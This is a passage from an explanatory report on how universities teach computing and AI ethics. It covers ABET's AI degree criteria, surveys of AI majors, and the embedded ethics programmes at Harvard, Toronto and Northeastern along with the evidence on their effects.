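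Michael Quinn's *On Teaching Computer Ethics within a Computer Science Department* (2006) surveyed a quarter of the accredited computer science programmes in the United States. More than half offered a course on the social and ethical implications of computing taught by their own computer scientists, and the practice seemed to be spreading. Quinn thought that some departments had created these courses in response to pressure from the accreditor. This is the best historical evidence that an accreditation rule can lead departments to create courses. But he surveyed only accredited programmes, so we can't tell from his figures how many of the courses would have existed without the rule.

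### New criteria for AI degrees

Until recently ABET had no separate criteria for degrees in AI. It released draft criteria for comment on 24 October 2025 (ABET, *Proposed Changes*). According to CSAB (2026), through which computing societies take part in ABET's work, ABET's computing commission approved the criteria in July 2026. If they passed the final vote on 6 November 2026, as CSAB expected, they would take effect in fall 2027.

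These criteria would apply to accredited degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or a similar term in the title. CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) calls for at least 42 credit hours of AI and computing, more than a third of a typical 120-credit American degree. These hours must cover seven fundamental topics, the last of which is "secure, ethical, and responsible AI", as well as advanced topics and at least one area where people apply AI. Another 9 credits go to mathematics and statistics, including optimisation.

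An AI degree with nothing on ethics could not meet this requirement, but it is only five words long. It does not mention alignment or the control of AI systems, and a department could cover it mostly with computer security. The one new ability the criteria add for graduates is to design, implement and evaluate AI solutions to complex problems. That ability includes nothing about harm, so any ethical assessment would still depend on the general outcome that applies to every computing degree.

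ABET is considering two related changes for all computing degrees. One would add "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the techniques, skills and tools that students must learn. Because it would appear in that list, the phrase seems to refer more to how students use AI tools in their work than to the AI systems they build. The other change would define professional responsibilities as obligations to individuals, organisations, society and the environment, as expressed in established codes of ethics. If the November vote approved them, both changes would be open to comment for a year before a final decision.

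### What courses and degrees contain

Two studies from 2020 examined course syllabuses. One of them, *What Do We Teach When We Teach Tech Ethics?* by Casey Fiesler, Natalie Garrett and Nathan Beard, counted the topics in 115 technology ethics courses. It included only courses that already taught ethics, so it shows what those courses contained but not how many computing students took one.

*More Than "If Time Allows"*, by the same three researchers, analysed 31 stand-alone AI ethics classes at 22 American universities and 20 technical AI courses at 12. The title alludes to ethics as the topic a lecturer reaches only if there is time left. The samples were small, and a syllabus does not show whether the class reached the ethics session or what students did there.

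*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger count, based on software that searches university websites for AI degrees and extracts their requirements. About a third of the links the software first found were wrong, so people checked them, and they also checked the type of every programme before the map went public. The map covers 569 institutions, which produced 86% of American computer science graduates in 2023. By April 2026 it showed 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors. It had complete requirements for 66 of the majors and 87 of the minors.

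| Required course | AI majors (66) | AI minors (87) |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

25 majors and 21 minors require an AI ethics course. Majors require ethics about as often as deep learning and natural language processing (each required by slightly more than a third), and much less often than machine learning (77%). Minors have less room for required courses, and 59 of the 87 name only one course that every student must take, usually general AI.

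Some of the 62% of AI majors that Muzny and colleagues counted as having no required course on the ethics of AI may still teach ethics. A major could fall in this group even if it requires a general computing ethics course or includes ethics sessions in its machine learning classes. A department that followed CS2023's advice to spread ethics through its technical courses might look worse on this measure than one that created a single separate course.

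Spreading ethics through AI courses also has the weakness that it reaches only the students who take them. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey of large computing departments in which 60% of respondents did not require an AI course for their general computing degree. Only 56 of the 149 departments invited took part, so the true share could be quite different. Wherever AI is optional, students who choose another subject miss the ethics sessions in the AI course, and some of them will later build products on top of AI models.

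### UNESCO and China

In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It calls on them to develop AI ethics curricula for all levels of education and to connect technical AI teaching with the human, ethical and social aspects of AI. The recommendation is not binding and sets no number of teaching hours that anyone could check. It is also addressed to governments, which in many countries do not decide what a university's computer science department teaches.

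China's guidance comes from a more powerful source, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council. In March 2022 they issued opinions on strengthening the governance of ethics in science and technology, which named AI as a priority field. The opinions call for ethics to be an important part of undergraduate and graduate education in relevant subjects, but only encourage universities to offer ethics courses.

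In 2023, ten Chinese government bodies issued a firmer rule, trial measures on ethics review that took effect that December. Universities and companies working in AI, medicine or the life sciences must set up an ethics review committee if their research involves sensitive areas. An inspector could verify compliance, but the requirement applies to research projects, so an undergraduate could graduate from a university with an active committee without taking an ethics class.

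### Whether a mandate produces teaching

The evidence that curriculum guidelines shape what universities teach is weak. Muzny and colleagues found no documentation of any university applying the ACM guidelines to its whole curriculum. They also describe a 2026 study that found a good match between existing AI courses and CS2023, but that study counted words and grouped courses with similar names, so a course could match the guidelines on ethics just because its description contains the word. Departments may well borrow from the guidelines without saying so, and the guidelines encourage programmes to choose which areas to emphasise.

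More than thirty years after the 1991 guidelines, CS2023 still found ethics training lacking. It says a series of public failures had led to the conclusion that computing professionals "are not as prepared as they should be", and it attributes data breaches and harmful software at least partly to missing training in ethics. ACM offers no comparison of graduates with and without such training, and some of those failures probably had more to do with what companies chose to sell than with what their programmers had studied.

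The case that accreditation leads to teaching is stronger than the case that curriculum guidelines do, because departments have to show assessed work and Quinn found actual courses in accredited programmes. Accreditation can guarantee some teaching, but its criteria do little to ensure that the teaching is more than brief.

Curriculum guidelines and accreditation rules don't supply teachers or space in a full timetable. In the 2024 survey, 95% of the departments that responded named a shortage of available faculty as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses. Cowit and colleagues, who gathered the views of 202 experts in 32 discussions, call it essential to embed ethics throughout the AI curriculum. They also recommend continuing training for faculty in AI and AI ethics, especially at institutions with few resources. If a department has nobody able to teach the subject, a new requirement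 could easily lead to no more than one guest lecture and a quiz on the ACM code.

The new AI criteria could provide a proper test. Muzny and colleagues plan to update their map about once a semester, so researchers could use it to follow AI majors that seek accreditation and similar majors that do not, from before fall 2027 until several years after. They would need to collect assignments and exams from both groups and count how many require students to find a fault in an AI system or to argue that nobody should build it. Counting course titles would not be enough, because the criteria require a topic but let each department choose the courses.

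## Ethics modules inside technical courses: Harvard and Toronto

CS2023 advises departments to spread ethics across their technical courses, but many of the people who teach those courses have never studied it. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme sends philosophers into computer science classes to solve this problem. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017, and several other universities have adapted it. The University of Toronto launched its version in 2020. Toronto has better evidence on the modules' effects, because its researchers compared students who had ethics modules with students who did not.

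### How a Harvard module works

Grosz was already teaching an elective on the design and ethics of intelligent systems. In one exercise, which appears in her slides *Embedded EthiCS* (2023), students imagined working on the "money team" of a social media company and listed the parts of a user's profile they would use to decide who saw an advertisement for a fitness product. Grosz and her colleagues write in their 2019 article *Embedded EthiCS* that even students who cared about ethics easily forgot about it when they had a technical problem to solve. They concluded that students should practise ethical reasoning during technical work often enough for it to become a habit.

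Before the semester starts, the course's professor and a philosopher, either an advanced doctoral student or a postdoctoral fellow, choose the module's topic, an ethical issue that arises from the technical material. Choosing early gives the philosopher time to learn that material. The philosopher then leads one or two class sessions with exercises and discussion, and sets an assignment. Depending on class size, the philosopher, the course's usual teaching assistants or the students themselves mark the assignment.

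The module for the introductory machine learning course returns to hiring. The philosopher described an employer whose hiring results correlated with applicants' race. The employer had a sound business reason for its method, but the method was also a product of past injustice. Students judged the case by two theories of discrimination. Under anti-classification, the wrong is treating people differently because of their race, so a rule that ignores race may be acceptable. Under anti-subordination, the wrong is keeping a disadvantaged group down, so the same rule may count as discrimination.

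The class also studied a mathematical result showing that several reasonable definitions of fairness usually cannot all hold at once. For example, suppose software screens 100 applicants from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants interviewed | 40 | 16 |
| Unsuitable applicants | 50 | 80 |
| Unsuitable applicants interviewed | 10 | 4 |

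In both groups, 80% of suitable applicants get an interview, and 80% of the people interviewed are suitable. But an unsuitable applicant has a 20% chance of an interview in group A and only a 5% chance in group B. The firm could make those chances equal, but then at least one of the first two percentages would differ between the groups. All three can match only if the groups have the same share of suitable applicants or the software never picks an unsuitable one.

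Better programming cannot settle which kind of equality to give up. The class used the two theories to discuss this conflict in COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. For the assignment, students had to design a hiring algorithm that would reduce the disparity between groups and still produce good results in the labour market, and defend their choices.

Another module raised a problem similar to Russell's point about wrong objectives. Students in a programming languages course had just learned to verify that a program meets its specification. The philosopher then asked what a specification would have to include for the program to behave in a morally acceptable way.

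The Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) describes a more recent module based on a 2023 accident in San Francisco. A driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car, which dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do. Students in a course on AI planning used the case to discuss how to design and train a system for situations that nobody had predicted.

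Discussion is difficult in CS50, Harvard's very large introductory course, so the philosophers helped its staff add short explanations and questions to the problem sets. For instance, after writing a program that recovers deleted data, students describe a case where recovering data would violate someone's privacy.

### Growth, staff and cost

The programme began with four courses and one doctoral student. It had reached a dozen courses by February 2019, according to The Harvard Crimson, and about 2,750 students by October 2020, according to Harvard Gazette (2020). By spring 2023, Grosz counted 9,500 students, 47 different courses and 125 modules taught.

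In the early years the founders had to work hard to persuade computer science professors to give up class time. Matthew Kopec, the programme's director, told the Harvard Gazette in 2025 that professors now ask for more modules than his staff can teach, and he attributes the change to ChatGPT. He recommends modules to other universities partly because a department can introduce them quickly, without first hiring a professor or getting a new course approved.

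The main resource these modules require is philosophers' time. According to *Embedded EthiCS*, one philosopher can handle three or four courses a semester by working 14 to 20 hours a week. Over a 13-week semester, that comes to about 45 to 87 hours per module, for one or two class sessions. The course's professor typically spends about three hours. Reusing a module takes less time than writing a new one, so the hours needed should fall as a university builds up a collection, though a module on chatbots will need rewriting more often than one on privacy in databases.

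Harvard advertised three postdoctoral posts for 2025–26, in which fellows would divide their time evenly between Embedded EthiCS and other work (Harvard University, *Embedded EthiCS Postdoctoral Fellowship in Philosophy*). Stanford planned to hire three or four fellows on similar terms for 2026–27 (McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, *Application Process for Embedded Ethics Fellowship*).

Universities without Harvard's money have often relied on grants. Mozilla funded several programmes through its Responsible Computer Science Challenge. Santa Clara University in California won one of these grants in 2019, and its *Embedding Ethics into Computing Curricula* offers case studies and introductory modules to teachers elsewhere. A Mozilla grant also paid for Georgetown University's workshops in courses from introductory AI to data privacy (Georgetown Ethics Lab, *Embedded Ethics Program*).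 The University of Nebraska–Lincoln, which began with a smaller version of Harvard's model, hired graduate assistants with money from two of its departments, its teaching centre and a private foundation (*Practical Ethics and Social Responsibility Outside the Philosophy Classroom*).

A grant can pay for writing modules, but somebody has to teach them every year. Even Harvard, eight years after its programme began, advertised the posts as "pending funding and program needs".

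### Students' complaints at Harvard

In surveys from the first 14 courses, more than 80% of students in every course said the session was interesting, and in all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These figures measure satisfaction, and they probably miss many of the students who stayed away, because students filled in the survey after the session.

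About 50 of nearly 200 students came to an ethics module in a later programming course that Sage Lattman attended and described in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (The Harvard Crimson, 2023). The philosopher spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible". The assignment was a 400-word essay on what an engineer should do about a design choice that would foreseeably cause harm. Lattman answered that the engineer should not make that choice, and thought any decent person would say the same. The session had not taught Lattman how to foresee harm, or what to do if a manager ordered such a choice.

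Other students agreed that the answers were often obvious in advance. Alexander Pedersen, a computer science student, thought his first module was really good and the later ones almost "funny-bad". He thought the philosophers who taught the later ones did not know the technical material well enough. Two other students enjoyed their modules. Salil Vadhan, who taught an algorithms course, said his students generally welcomed the module, which came with a homework problem on modelling fairness mathematically.

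Wang (2023) reports similar complaints in *Beyond Embedding Ethics* about how little the modules counted. One student skipped her module because the assignment was ungraded, and another wrote an essay that nobody marked.

Both articles rely on a handful of students, so they can't show how common these opinions were, but they describe courses that departed from the founders' advice. Grosz and her colleagues recommend that the assignment count towards the grade, even if only slightly, and that the professor attend the session and mention the topic at other times in the course. These steps let students see that the module is part of the course. Kopec told Wang that he depends on professors to integrate the modules in this way and that they have limited time.

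Better marking would not fully answer Lattman's objection, because an hour is too short to teach both a set of concepts and a way of acting on them. The founders never expected a single module to be enough. They predicted that modules in many courses would have a compounding effect. Simmons said much the same to The Harvard Crimson, and added that the real test would be the work graduates do in industry. Researchers at Toronto tested the prediction about repeated modules, which is easier to check than graduates' later work.

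### Toronto's contact-tracing module

Toronto's Embedded Ethics Education Initiative began with 400 students in its first year and now has over 10,000 course enrolments a year, though one student can be counted several times. On the University of Toronto's *About Us* page, the initiative's leaders thank Grosz and her colleague Jeff Behrends for their advice. Computer scientists and philosophers design and teach the modules together. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, a module typically includes some preparation, two hours of class time and a graded assignment.

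The modules cover a wide range of topics. In a game design course, students learn how to make a game compelling, then discuss addiction and features that switch the game off. In a machine learning course, they discuss whether a recommender system like Netflix's should give people what they prefer or aim at something else, such as their well-being. This is a question about value alignment, even if the class doesn't use that term.

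The module that Toronto's researchers tested teaches first-year programmers about contact tracing, which means tracking whom an infected person has met. The University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing* divides the module into two parts. In the first, students learn about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Each point represents a person and each line a contact, so a program can start from an infected person and follow the lines to find everyone who needs a warning.

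Students then discover that such a system can reveal private information. Suppose Ann has met only Bo in the past two weeks. If she receives a warning, she knows that Bo is infected, even though the system never named him. Bo has also met Cy and Dee, so if he receives a warning, he can't tell which of his three contacts is infected.

Next, students look at the system from the point of view of several stakeholders. One is an overworked hospital doctor who wants as much data as possible to slow the disease. Another has a chronic illness and an insecure job, and is afraid of a leak. Students argue for their assigned stakeholder, whatever their own views. Each stakeholder has a name, a picture and a life story. Diane Horton, who leads the programme's assessment, says in *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* that these characters let students think through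 an issue without having to announce their own opinion. The exercise is a short stakeholder analysis, which CS2023 leaves out of its core.

The second part covers possible solutions. Removing names from the data does not reliably hide who people are, because somebody who spends every night at one address and every weekday at one office is still easy to identify. Not collecting locations or health information at all is safer, since the system then has none to leak, but it weakens the protection of public health. It also would not protect Bo, because Ann needs only the warning and her own memory to work out that he is infected.

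For homework, students justify a design decision to a stakeholder who would have preferred a different one. For example, they might explain to the doctor why the app won't record where people met. This is harder than Lattman's essay because either choice hurts somebody, so students can't settle the question by appealing to "do no harm".

### The 2022 comparison

Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues tested both parts of the module in the winter term of 2021, in a second programming course for students who planned to major in computer science. The comparison group took a different second programming course with no ethics modules. At the start and end of the study, students in both groups answered six questions about their interest in ethics and technology and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues, which gave a total score out of 42. The results below come from *Notes on ‘Embedding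 Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?’*, a summary of the researchers' paper.

| | With modules (217 students) | Without modules (624 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at the start | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| Average score at the end | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Gain | 4.25 | 0.34 |
| Standard deviation at the end | 5.87 | 7.15 |

Students who took the modules, which consisted of two classes and some homework worth 1% of the course grade, gained 3.9 points more than the others and finished 4.18 points ahead. The standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary, was about 6.8 for the two groups combined. The standardised difference is therefore 4.18 divided by 6.8, or about 0.6, which is substantial for such a small addition to a course. If the scores followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student from the module group would outscore one from the other group about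 two times in three.

Neither the pandemic nor practice with the survey can explain the gap between the two groups. Contact tracing was in the news all that winter and might have made students more interested in privacy, but the comparison group lived through the same pandemic and its average score hardly changed. Those students had also seen the questions before.

The main weakness is that students were not randomly assigned to the two courses. The comparison group had a higher share of women than the module group (38% compared with 24%) and of students who were the first in their families to go to university or college (15% compared with 6%). The groups' starting scores were almost the same, which makes it less likely that the module group already cared more about ethics, but the groups might still have changed differently without the modules. The courses also differed in other ways, and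 a good instructor could have raised students' interest in many topics, including ethics.

The scores are also self-reports of interest and confidence, which may not reflect skill. Students who rated themselves highly on one of the six questions tended to do so on the others (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability, was 0.90 at the end), but this consistency does not show that the ratings reflect skill. Students also knew what the modules were meant to achieve, so some may have given the answers they thought their teachers wanted. Even so, the modules probably raised students' interest and confidence, at least until the end of term.

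### Repeated modules and work placements

Horton, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, studied students who had modules in more than one course. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* summarises three of their results, all based on self-reported interest and confidence. The benefit of a first module found in 2022 appeared again. Students who had several modules in the same term gained no more than students who had one. Scores fell between terms, but a module in a later term returned them to the earlier level.

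The modules seem to restore an attitude that fades. The results do not show the compounding effect that the founders of Harvard's program had predicted. Horton and colleagues conclude that a modest number of modules, spaced over a degree, may be enough to keep interest and confidence up. Toronto aimed for a typical computer science student to have at least one module in each of the four years by 2025.

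A department with little money could therefore spread a few modules across the years and still get most of the measured benefit. But the scores may miss some of what later modules teach. A student who discovers how hard it is to anonymise data might become better at protecting privacy but less confident, and a measure of confidence would not show that improvement. The founders' prediction was also about habits of thought, which could keep developing after interest had levelled off. Measuring students' skill after one, three and six modules would be a fairer test of their prediction.

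In the third study, published in 2024, Horton, David Liu and colleagues followed students into work placements. They examined whether the modules had led students to learn more about ethics on their own, whether students were better able to recognise ethical issues at work, and whether they said the modules had helped them deal with those issues. According to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*, the results suggest that modules can have this kind of effect, but further assessment is needed. Horton was more definite when she told the university's news service that the team has evidence of students getting better at spotting ethical problems on the job.

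A cautious reading of the evidence is safer because the programme gathers it through surveys, including surveys about placements, in which students describe themselves. Some students also had more chance than others to notice a problem. One who handles medical records will meet privacy questions every day, while one who tests printer software may report no problems because none arose.

Even so, these answers describe real events, so they are more informative than answers about imagined ones. One student, working as a data engineer, said the modules had helped them recognise personal data that might not have been collected ethically and handle it more carefully. Another added accessibility features that nobody had asked for. The Schwartz Reisman Institute presents these accounts as testimonials, so they are probably among the programme's best stories.

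The Toronto researchers are also running a study that follows students over several years and compares them with students who had no modules. The latest study of results on their publications list is from 2024, followed only by a conference poster from June 2025. As more of Toronto's courses include modules, it will get harder to find computer science students there who have never had one.

### Who should teach it

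The founders of Harvard's program chose philosophers because computer scientists were reluctant to teach ethics alone. Grosz told the Harvard Gazette that her colleagues thought ethics was important but lacked the expertise to teach it. Georgia Tech reports that some computing teachers resist teaching ethics because they think technical material will do more to help students find jobs, and others because they believe ethics brings politics into the classroom.

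Philosophers are also used to questions that have more than one defensible answer. Students who have spent years on problem sets often find such questions difficult, so in Harvard's modules the philosopher shows them how to argue for a position before they try it. A computer scientist, though, knows which technical fixes would work and will still be teaching the class the following week. Students may also take ethics more seriously when it comes from the person who grades their code. Evan Peck's hiring assignment shows that a computer scientist can teach a good ethics lesson without a philosopher.

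Other critics think both groups leave too much out. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021), in *You Can't Sit With Us*, argue that AI ethics teaching relies on an "exclusionary pedagogy", which simplifies ethics to fit computational approaches. In the fairness exercise, for example, a class can spend an hour deciding which percentages to equalise and never ask how recruiters use the software's recommendations, or whether people from group B have stopped applying. A sociologist would want to interview the recruiters and applicants before choosing a formula.

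In *Oh No, Not Another Trolley!*, Williams, Smarr and colleagues (2021) studied computing students' written answers to ethical scenarios. They object to the search for fairer procedures, arguing that some systems may be inherently unethical even if they are fair. By that standard, an assignment to design a fair hiring algorithm starts too late, because it assumes that the firm should have one. Harvard's programme intends students to ask whether to build a system at all, but they can easily skip that question when an assignment ends in a design.

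Nicki Washington, a computer scientist at Duke University, includes more social science in her own elective on race, gender, class and computing, which Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023) describes. Students first study identity, forms of oppression and the policies that include or exclude people. They then examine technologies such as facial recognition and health care algorithms, and ask whom the designers imagined as the normal user. The course grew from 20 students to 100.

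The criticism by Raji and colleagues applies only partly to Harvard's programme, because people from outside computing help decide what students learn. Nearly all of them are philosophers, though, and a philosopher who can explain theories of discrimination may know little about how companies hire. Grosz's 2023 slides list the social sciences among the programme's current and future collaborations.

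The founders, Grosz and Simmons, gave a practical answer to calls for something more ambitious before the critique appeared. In their 2019 *Letter to the Editor* of The Harvard Crimson, they wrote that they would welcome more courses fully combining computer science and philosophy but did not have the faculty to teach them. Adding social scientists would make the shortage worse unless they replaced philosophers in some modules. That seems sensible where the main question is how people use a system. Someone who studies teenagers' use of social media could teach a module on recommender systems, while a philosopher kept the one on theories of discrimination.

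None of the Toronto studies compared different kinds of teacher. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on the modules together, so the gain of 3.9 points can't be credited to either group. A university with a large programming course could test whether the kind of teacher matters by giving every section the same module and randomly assigning each section a philosopher, a social scientist or only the usual instructor.

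The philosophers Pedersen complains about may lack technical knowledge more because their contracts are short than because they trained in philosophy. Harvard's fellowships last three years at most, so a philosopher who has learned enough computer science to teach these modules well soon has to leave. Kopec told Wang that one permanent post in computer science and another in philosophy would solve many of the programme's problems.

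## A course method for designing with human values: Northeastern University

Northeastern University in Boston already has the kind of permanent posts that Kopec wants for Harvard. Meica Magnani and Vance Ricks, who lead the ethics modules in its technical courses, each hold a teaching post shared between philosophy and computer science. Kopec worked on these modules before he moved to Harvard. The modules are built around value sensitive design, so students can practise the same steps on a care robot in one course and on software that ranks job candidates in another.

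### How value sensitive design works

Batya Friedman introduced the term in the mid-1990s and developed the method with colleagues at the University of Washington. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as anything a person or group considers important in life, such as clean air or morning tea. The paper concentrates on values with ethical importance and lists thirteen that computer systems often affect, including privacy, autonomy, accountability and calmness.

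Designers start by listing stakeholders. Direct stakeholders use the system or its output, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records, whose designers often considered insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses but paid too little attention to patients' privacy.

Designers then carry out three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, they decide whom the system affects, what the relevant values mean and where those values conflict. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys or observation, partly to find out whether people's actions match what they say. In a technical investigation, they examine which features of the technology help or hinder a value, and then build features that support it better.

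These investigations don't follow a fixed order, as shown by an early project on cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. Friedman's team first worked out what informed consent to a cookie would require. The visitor needs to know the likely benefits and harms, understand them, be competent to decide, choose freely and have a clear chance to refuse. The team then compared versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer from 1995 to 1999. Both had improved, but they still accepted every cookie unless the user changed the settings.

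The team then changed the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each new cookie. While evaluating the design, they realised that people who face too many requests for consent stop reading them, so they went back to their definition of informed consent and added another criterion, minimal distraction.

### An example: screening families for visits

Suppose a county's child-welfare office receives 1,000 reports of possible abuse or neglect each month and has enough staff to visit 200 families. It wants software that scores each report so that staff can visit the most urgent cases first.

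The conceptual investigation begins by identifying the people involved. The staff who answer the phones and see the scores are direct stakeholders. Parents and children are indirect stakeholders, even though the score may determine whether a social worker visits them. The teachers and neighbours who make reports are also indirect stakeholders. Because the list could be endless, Friedman and colleagues suggest prioritising indirect stakeholders who are strongly affected and large groups who are somewhat affected. Young children cannot easily speak for themselves, so an advocate may have to represent them.

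Next, the designers list the benefits and harms for each group and the value each one involves. A missed case of abuse concerns a child's welfare, an unnecessary visit concerns a family's privacy and autonomy, and a score that nobody can explain concerns accountability. The designers also need to define these values. If "safety" means that no child suffers a serious injury, the software should look for different families than if it means that nobody makes a second report.

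For the empirical investigation, they interview staff and parents and keep asking why. One mother accepts that the office keeps records of its own visits but objects to its using her drug-treatment records. When asked why, she says she would have avoided treatment if she had known the office would use them. The designers had missed this harm: the software could discourage parents from getting help and so put their children at greater risk.

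The technical investigation can show how many more children in danger the office would miss without those records. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 reports concern a child in serious danger. With the treatment records, the 200 highest-scoring reports include 60 of these children, and without them, 54. Protecting the parents' privacy would then mean missing six more children a month. Designers who use the method treat such a conflict as a limit to work within, and first look for a way to serve both values. A change in office policy might help. If a second member of staff read the 50 reports just below the cut-off and found four of the six children, the office would miss only two more a month.

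*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) describes a technique called value dams and flows for handling the conflicts that remain. The designers drop any option that even a small share of stakeholders strongly object to (a dam), then favour the remaining options that many people like (a flow). If 100 people rated four options and the designers set the limit for strong objections at 10%, the results might look like this.

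| Option | Strongly object | Like it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use drug-treatment records | 24 | 45 | Drop |
| Send a visitor automatically above a certain score | 15 | 38 | Drop |
| Let families see and correct their records | 3 | 66 | Favour |
| Hide the score until staff have recorded their own view | 6 | 31 | Keep as a lower priority |

The technique protects minorities from options they strongly oppose only if enough of them take part. The six children have no vote, and if only eight of the 100 people were parents whom the office had investigated, all eight could object to an option and still fall below the limit.

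### What Northeastern teaches

Northeastern began its Values Analysis in Design modules in autumn 2019 with a grant from Mozilla. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues describe them in *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*. The modules concentrate on the conceptual investigation, for which the team considers philosophers especially well suited. Students learn about interviews and prototypes but don't have time to carry out a full study.

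Much of this work consists of making distinctions, as in a module from the robotics course described in *Value Analysis Design* (Ricks, 2023). Students design a robot to help care for people who are ill, old or very young. They first separate caring about someone, which is a feeling, from caring for someone, which includes lifting and feeding them. A robot can care for a patient without caring about them, so students have to consider how to keep a lonely patient from believing that the robot has feelings. They also write down what their robot must never do.

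The team designed the modules to change four beliefs that it had often met in the classroom:

- Technology is a neutral tool, so only its users are responsible for any ethical problems.
- Ethics comes after design and is a job for compliance staff or an oversight board.
- The law settles what is right.
- Every ethical problem has a technical solution.

The module takes up two 100-minute sessions of the course Foundations of Artificial Intelligence. Magnani starts the first with the Moral Machine, an MIT website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill if it can't save everyone. In one case, the car can either continue and kill two jaywalkers or swerve and kill one person crossing legally. Students discuss which facts should matter, first in small groups and then as a class. They then consider whether a survey of public opinion is a good guide to how such cars should behave,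 since the most popular choice may still be wrong.

Magnani then offers value sensitive design as an alternative and explains how to do a stakeholder analysis. The class proposes technical changes or new policies that might reduce the conflicts it has found, and looks for faults in each proposal. The session ends with a discussion of how self-driving cars might change existing institutions and habits. It includes about 30 minutes of lecturing, 30 of group work and 40 of whole-class discussion.

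The second session is about bias in automated decisions. In a 15-minute lecture, Magnani explains that bias can come from an institution's goals, individual designers or training data that reflects past injustice. Small groups then spend 45 minutes on real systems, including facial recognition and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to screen child-welfare reports. They look for possible sources of bias, predict the harm and identify social conditions that could make it worse. The whole class compares findings for the last 40 minutes.

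Each student then writes a values analysis of one AI application, such as autonomous weapons or health care robots. They give examples of direct and indirect stakeholders, identify possible conflicts between them, and describe the worst that could happen if the application became widespread. The work should take about an hour and counts as part of that week's problem set. Computer science teaching assistants mark it using criteria that Magnani wrote.

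This assignment is a fair test of whether students can find people a designer might overlook, but it doesn't test whether they can interview those people or change a design as a result. Ricks lists the amount of jargon among the weaknesses of such short modules, says there is a lot to fit into a session or two, and doubts that students will remember the method afterwards.

### The autumn 2021 study

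Kopec and colleagues tested the modules in seven sections of five courses, on AI, natural language processing, web development, cybersecurity and data mining. They preregistered their hypotheses, analyses and rules for excluding answers, which made it harder to pick out favourable results later.

The courses began with 462 enrolments from 416 different students. Of these, 329 answered the survey before the modules and 335 afterwards. The researchers then excluded some students, including those who answered too quickly, attended no session or did not complete exactly one survey before and one after. That left 189 students with usable pairs of answers, 45% of the 416. They were probably more careful than their classmates and may have taken the modules more seriously.

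Students rated their agreement with each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The team hoped for more agreement with every statement about design except the one on the law. It reported no standardised effect sizes, so the changes below, expressed in standard deviations, are estimates from the standard errors in its charts.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | p-value | Change in standard deviations |
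|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology design is value laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 | below 0.001 | 0.38 |
| It is important to consider the moral implications of each design choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | below 0.01 | 0.13 |
| All design choices that the law fully permits are morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | below 0.05 | −0.19 |
| Designers need to work with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
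| Before enrolling, I was confident that I wanted to study computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | not given | 0.06 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the module had no effect. The first three changes are statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and the fourth is not. Kopec and colleagues name the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two separate groups, but their p-values better fit the signed-rank test, which compares each student's two answers. They probably named the wrong test by mistake.

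The last statement served as a check, because an ethics module cannot change how confident somebody was before university. Agreement with it still rose by 0.08, as much as for the statement about considering the moral implications of each choice. When the researchers compared the other changes with this rise, only those for the statements on value-laden design and the law remained significant.

Even these two results have limits. The biggest change was on the only statement that uses the term "value laden", so some students may have agreed more because they had learned what the term meant. Students already disagreed strongly with the statement about the law at the start, and half gave the strongest possible answer. More than 60% did so on the second and fourth statements. Kopec and colleagues point out that these students had no room to improve on a five-point scale. Three of the four beliefs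 also seem to have been less common than the team had thought.

After the modules, students also rated what they had gained. The averages were 4.13 for noticing ethical implications, 4.23 for appreciating the range of ethical concerns, 4.03 for motivation to deal with such concerns at work and 3.88 for knowing how to find help. To check whether students were just giving answers they thought would please, the team also asked if the module had made them better programmers. The average was only 2.58, which the researchers take as evidence against such bias. However, students who wanted to please an ethics teacher would have known that the module was not expected to improve their programming, so they could have given this question a low rating too.

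All these answers are self-reports, and the study, unlike Toronto's, had no comparison group. Kopec and colleagues were also evaluating their own programme, and two of them, Magnani and Ricks, taught the modules. Marks given to the values analyses by someone outside the team would have been better evidence of skill.

The study makes a stronger case that universities can run the modules with few staff. Northeastern has no doctoral programme in philosophy and used no postdoctoral fellows that term. The modules took up the equivalent of one course in each teacher's load. The computer science professors were often only slightly involved, although Harvard's founders had called their participation crucial. Kopec and colleagues conclude that many more universities could run successful modules. They have shown that a university can run modules this way, but not that students learn as much as they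 would with the professor's help.

### Are the four beliefs mistakes?

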